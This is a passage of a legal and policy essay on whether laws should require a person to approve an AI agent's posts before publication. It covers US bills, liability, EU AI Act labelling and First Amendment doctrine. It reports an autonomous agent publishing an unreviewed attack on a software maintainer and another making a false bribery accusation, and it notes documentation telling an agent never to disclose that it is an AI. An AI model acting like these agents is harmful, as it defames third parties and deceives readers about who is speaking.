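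The definition of high risk needs more work. Nearly everything an agent publishes, including a polite comment on somebody's code, affects third parties, so a literal reading would turn the narrow rule into the broad one. A statute could instead list the acts that need approval, such as accusing an identifiable person of something or writing to the police. The software would then have to detect accusations, and it would sometimes miss one.

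Yao thinks a single permission given at set-up does little once an agent has been acting for a long time. Many operators would prefer to give permission only once, because they set up an agent to avoid making decisions one at a time.

### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a federal law under which people would authorise an agent once and could withdraw that authority later. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June, would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint agents to shop, change settings and manage what they post. The user's express authorisation would have to be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". An agent would also need specific permission to pass its authority to another company's agent. The draft's list of agents' duties does not include asking before individual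 acts, so an agent with authority over a user's posts could publish a post without showing it to anyone first.

The draft would instead require the agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep real-time records. Most of these duties protect the user. For example, the agent must avoid foreseeable harm to the user, but the draft has no matching duty towards a stranger the agent writes about. The user can see the records on request and order the agent to delete them, which would not help somebody in Shambaugh's position.

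People who run their own agents would have to register them with the FTC before using the platforms' special connections for agents. This is unusual because most AI rules leave hobbyists out. But the platforms' duties apply only to services with more than 50 million monthly US customers or subscribers, and an agent that posts to its own website would not need a large platform's permission. The FTC could set special terms for sensitive commercial settings and might use that power to require consent for some acts, such as payments.

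Warner formally introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised. The bill's main purpose is to promote competition by stopping large platforms from shutting out agents made by other companies, so it would probably increase the number of agents that post on people's behalf.

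### Liability without a mandate

Opponents of a mandate would let operators decide how much of an agent's output to review and hold them liable when they choose badly. Operators know what their agents write about, and they can change their precautions faster than a legislature can amend a statute. California's AB 316 and the Hawley-Murphy and Trahan bills all rely on liability instead of required approval.

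In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits control a risk better than regulation does when the people creating the risk understand it better than a regulator would. Lawsuits also save public money, because courts get involved only after somebody is harmed. But the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on people who could not pay for the harm they cause or who will probably never be sued.

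The earlier example of an agent that writes about named people shows how much this matters. Reading one of those posts cost the operator $1 and prevented an expected loss of $10. An operator who cares only about money compares the $1 with what they expect to pay themselves. If q is the chance that an injured person identifies the operator, wins and collects in full, reading the post saves the operator

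q × $10.

The operator will therefore read the post only if q is more than 10%. A company that publishes under its own name may well face a risk that high. An anonymous hobbyist with few savings probably doesn't, even though their post can do the same damage.

Liability also works badly when agents write about public figures, because the test in *St. Amant v. Thompson* favours operators who never look at a draft. Raising the damages would not change this, since operators could still avoid them by not looking. A legal duty to read the post would remove the advantage of not looking, which is perhaps the best argument for having a mandate as well as liability.

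Even without a new statute, courts could also treat the lack of an approval step as evidence of carelessness, but that would help only private plaintiffs such as Shambaugh.

### Labels under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not require anyone to approve an agent's post before it is published, but it does require a label on some unreviewed posts. Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Deployers, the act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority, must disclose that software generated or altered such text, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

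The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a high standard for review. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling, running an automated check or approving the text after a glance does not count. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the review, the text needs a label again. Under the guidelines, whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish contact details, so an injured person would know whom to contact. The guidelines do not bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

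Most approval gates would not meet this standard. An operator who spent 30 seconds reviewing each draft would still have to label it. An operator who claims the exception also needs evidence. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules requires documented review procedures, and asserting that somebody reviewed the text is not enough. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July.

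Suppose the retired engineer with the blog about bridge repairs lived in the EU and earned a regular income from advertising. She would have needed no label during the three months when she read every post, provided she checked the facts, but she would have had to add one once she stopped reading. Even with a label, her agent could have published the false accusation of bribery without breaching Article 50(4), and the contractor could still have lost his $50,000.

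The rule also has large gaps:

- It does not apply to private messages, so an agent could email an accusation to somebody's employer without a label.
- It does not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes and share them on social media. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably qualify, unless the agent's work brought in regular income.
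- It does not give the injured person damages. National authorities enforce it, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 50(1) may matter more for agents. It requires providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission interprets this to mean that an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. If MJ Rathbun had done that, Shambaugh would have known at once whom to contact. However, the article only requires people to be told that the system is AI, so a court might reject the Commission's broader reading.

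Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to developers who release only components for other people to build into a system. OpenClaw's developers could argue that their program is such a component because it does nothing without a model. If that argument failed, the sample instruction in OpenClaw's documentation telling an agent never to identify itself as an AI would be hard to defend in Europe.

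Supporters of disclosure say that it takes little effort and lets readers decide how much to trust a text. But a label might not make readers sceptical. HIIG warns that people can find automatically generated text more credible than a human author's, because it seems to rest on data and to have no personal interest behind it. The attack on Shambaugh, with its percentages and its count of his past contributions, is the sort of text that might seem more credible for this reason.

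US law on disclosure is narrower. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law doesn't cover an angry post about a software maintainer, because the post isn't meant to do either.

### Is an unread post anyone's protected speech?

Any US law requiring approval would have to comply with the First Amendment. Software has no constitutional rights, so the amendment protects a post that nobody read before publication only if the post counts as some person's speech or readers have a right to receive it.

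*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, but it did not settle the question. The company argued that its chatbot's messages to a teenager who later killed himself were protected. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" this so early in the case, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her ruling.

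Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks could remove posts. The Supreme Court's majority thought that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to show. Barrett asked whether that would still be true if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and let it decide what is hateful. In that case, perhaps no human with constitutional rights has made an expressive choice. Barrett did not resolve the question, and no other justice joined her opinion. MJ Rathbun's operator gave up even more control than the owners in her example, because the agent wrote the post as well as deciding to publish it.

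Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024) that AI-generated text has no protected speaker. He reasons that a company that trains a model to write about almost anything isn't trying to communicate any particular message, and that the model isn't a person. On this reasoning, an operator who reads a draft and posts it is speaking, but one who never sees it may not be. Requiring approval would then add a step that turns the agent's text into the operator's speech.

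Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach the opposite conclusion in "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023). They agree that software has no rights but argue that the First Amendment protects the people who create AI systems, the people who use them to communicate, and the public that reads the output. They can cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist literature from abroad, even though foreign governments have no First Amendment rights.

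Operators can also rely on *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The Supreme Court held that a parade was the organisers' own expression even though they admitted many groups with different messages and did little to select them. MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that the agent's blog was also their expression, because they chose its subject and combative tone. But the parade's messages came from people, and the organisers were defending their choice to exclude a particular group, whereas the operator made no choice about this post.

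If Salib is right, the consequences would extend beyond approval gates to defamation law. The Supreme Court requires fault in defamation cases to protect speech. If an unread post were nobody's speech, states might be free to hold operators liable for false statements without proof of fault. A governor defamed by an agent might no longer have to prove actual malice. Operators therefore have a strong reason to argue that an unread post is protected speech, even if they also want to deny being the speaker.

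The strongest argument for protecting AI-written posts seems to be readers' rights, since a reader can learn from a text whoever or whatever produced it. But it is a better argument against banning these posts than against delaying them. If the law required approval, readers would lose only the posts that the operator rejects or never reads.

### Would a gate restrain speech or regulate a tool?

A law requiring operators to approve posts before an agent publishes them might be constitutional even if unread posts are protected. US courts are most hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops a publication before it appears. Under an approval requirement, the operator decides whether to publish, and no official sees the draft. The operator can approve a post with a click.

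*Lamont* shows that requiring even a small step can make a law unconstitutional. The Supreme Court struck down a law that had the post office hold foreign communist literature until the addressee returned a card asking for it, because people would be afraid to tell the government that they wanted such material. An approval step on the operator's own computer reveals nothing to the government, so it should discourage fewer people. A law requiring operators to submit their approval records to a regulator would be harder to defend.

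The government has more freedom to regulate how people speak than what they say. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required musicians in a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician, so that concerts would not disturb the neighbours. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it applied to all music and left the performers free to play what they liked. A rule requiring an approval gate on every unattended agent resembles the city's rule, because it concerns the equipment and applies to every message.

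Cases on recorded telephone calls are closer still. Minnesota prohibited such calls unless the recipient had agreed to receive them or a live operator first obtained consent. A candidate for governor challenged the law, and a federal appeals court upheld it in *Van Bergen v. Minnesota* (1995) because it applied regardless of the message. In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), another federal appeals court struck down a South Carolina law that restricted recorded calls only if their messages were commercial or political.

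Requiring approval only for posts about identifiable people is the most efficient way to prevent harm, but such a law would depend on what a post says. Courts would probably subject it to strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law that covered every post would have a better chance in court, but it would make operators spend most of their time reviewing harmless comments.

A legislature could set approval rules that do not depend on what the text says. It could require approval for any form sent to a police or government website, which would have covered the Philadelphia tip. It could also require approval for any post longer than 500 words. That rule would have covered the attack on Shambaugh, which was about 1,100 words long, but it would miss a ten-word post accusing somebody of bribery.

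A court would also ask whether the approval requirement was necessary. Minnesota was protecting people from phone calls that interrupted them at home, whereas nobody has to read a blog. Protecting reputations is a legitimate aim, but the state already has defamation law for that, and requiring approval would delay true statements as well as false ones. The state's best response would be that defamation law often cannot reach an operator who is anonymous or who avoids knowing what the agent writes.

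Rules for developers would raise the separate question of how far the government can regulate code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does. It would be fairly easy to defend requiring companies to sell agents with the approval gate switched on, since that rule concerns what the product does. Requiring volunteers to write a gate into any agent code they publish would come closer to telling them what to say.

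Requiring labels would not avoid these problems. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making pregnancy clinics display notices the state had written. A US version of Article 50(4) would also compel operators to speak, so it might meet the same objection unless it covered only commercial posts.

### A click that shifts the blame

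Critics of compulsory approval expect it to become a formality. European websites have to ask before they set most tracking cookies, and many visitors dismiss the question without reading it. Paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation gates. Even a useless click would give others somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

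Suppose a company tells a junior employee to approve 600 posts a day, and one of them defames a competitor. The company may say that the employee approved the post, and the developer may say that its software prompted the employee for approval, as the law required. But the employee had less than a minute for each post and no power to slow the agent down.

The law can prevent much of this. The European Commission treats the company, not the employees who work under its instructions, as the deployer, and does not count approval without real engagement as review. In the US, vicarious liability would normally keep the company responsible for the employee's carelessness. A statute could add that a user's consent does not excuse a developer whose approval prompts showed too little of the text or appeared too often.

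In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. A law on AI agents could similarly require companies to put invented accusations in the approval queue and report how many their reviewers caught. Those results would be much better evidence that review works than a record of reviewers clicking "approve".

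Shifting blame to the person who clicked is less of a concern when the operator works alone. MJ Rathbun's operator chose the agent's character, its accounts and its freedom to post, so they would be blamed for their own project. Approval would also have let Shambaugh point to a person who had at least been shown the attack. A public figure would gain less, because someone who approves a post without reading it still has no doubts about its truth.

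### Hobbyists and open-source code

Anyone can delete the approval step from open-source software, and an operator who hides their name will probably never be caught. Companies would be the most likely to comply, but they already have reasons to be careful. A strict law might also make people hide what they are doing. In *AI/LLM discussion thread*, a June 2026 mailing-list discussion among developers of open-source mapping software, erentar2002 (2026) worried that projects which ban AI entirely may push contributors to use it secretly, which could be worse than using it openly.

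Legislators could put the duty on businesses that are easier to find. The law could require companies that sell agents to supply a working approval step, and model companies could make using one a condition of service. MJ Rathbun's operator used commercial models, so the companies providing them could have suspended the operator's accounts. But the operator switched between providers, and someone who runs a downloaded model has no provider to enforce such a condition.

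Requiring approval by default would help, though many Claude Code users turned their approval requests off. The main benefit might come later in court, where an operator who had deliberately removed a legally required approval step would find it hard to persuade a jury that they had taken reasonable care. The law could therefore be useful even if regulators never inspected a hobbyist's computer, provided the injured person could identify the operator.

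The EU's exemption for personal use avoids policing hobbyists, but it also covers the kind of operator who caused the best-known case. Exempting hobbyists from paperwork, such as detailed records of each review, would be more sensible than exempting them from the duty to read an accusation before publishing it.

### Useful posts that would arrive late

Some posts are valuable because they can go out without waiting for a person's approval. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI-written storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media page. Article 50(4) of the AI Act lets the institute publish the warning immediately with a label. If the law required approval for every public act, the warning might have to wait until a forecaster was available to approve it. The Act also exempts some police uses from labelling, and the Commission gives the example of an urgent, unreviewed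 warning about a terrorist threat.

Agents can also help people who have little time or power. The Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) argues that truly independent agents could help users avoid manipulative website designs, find better deals and check facts on a large scale. Requiring approval could benefit companies, because a person who has to approve every message to a complaints department may give up.

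Supporters of required approval can answer most of these objections with exceptions. Emergency warnings could go out immediately, and so could routine replies that make no claims about anyone. A harder objection is that a person may not be the best checker for the posts that do need a check. In Anthropic's test, the automated system stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. If automated checks also prove better than people at spotting harmful posts, a law requiring human review could make operators use the worse method. Article 50(4) has this weakness, since the Commission does not accept automated review as a substitute for a human reader.

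A law could let software screen every post and require a person to check the facts in only the ones it flags, before they go out. The person is needed because software still cannot tell whether an accusation is true. Companies could afford this for their agents, since they would read only a handful of posts a day. In the US, the law would still have to overcome the objection that the software selects those posts based on their content.
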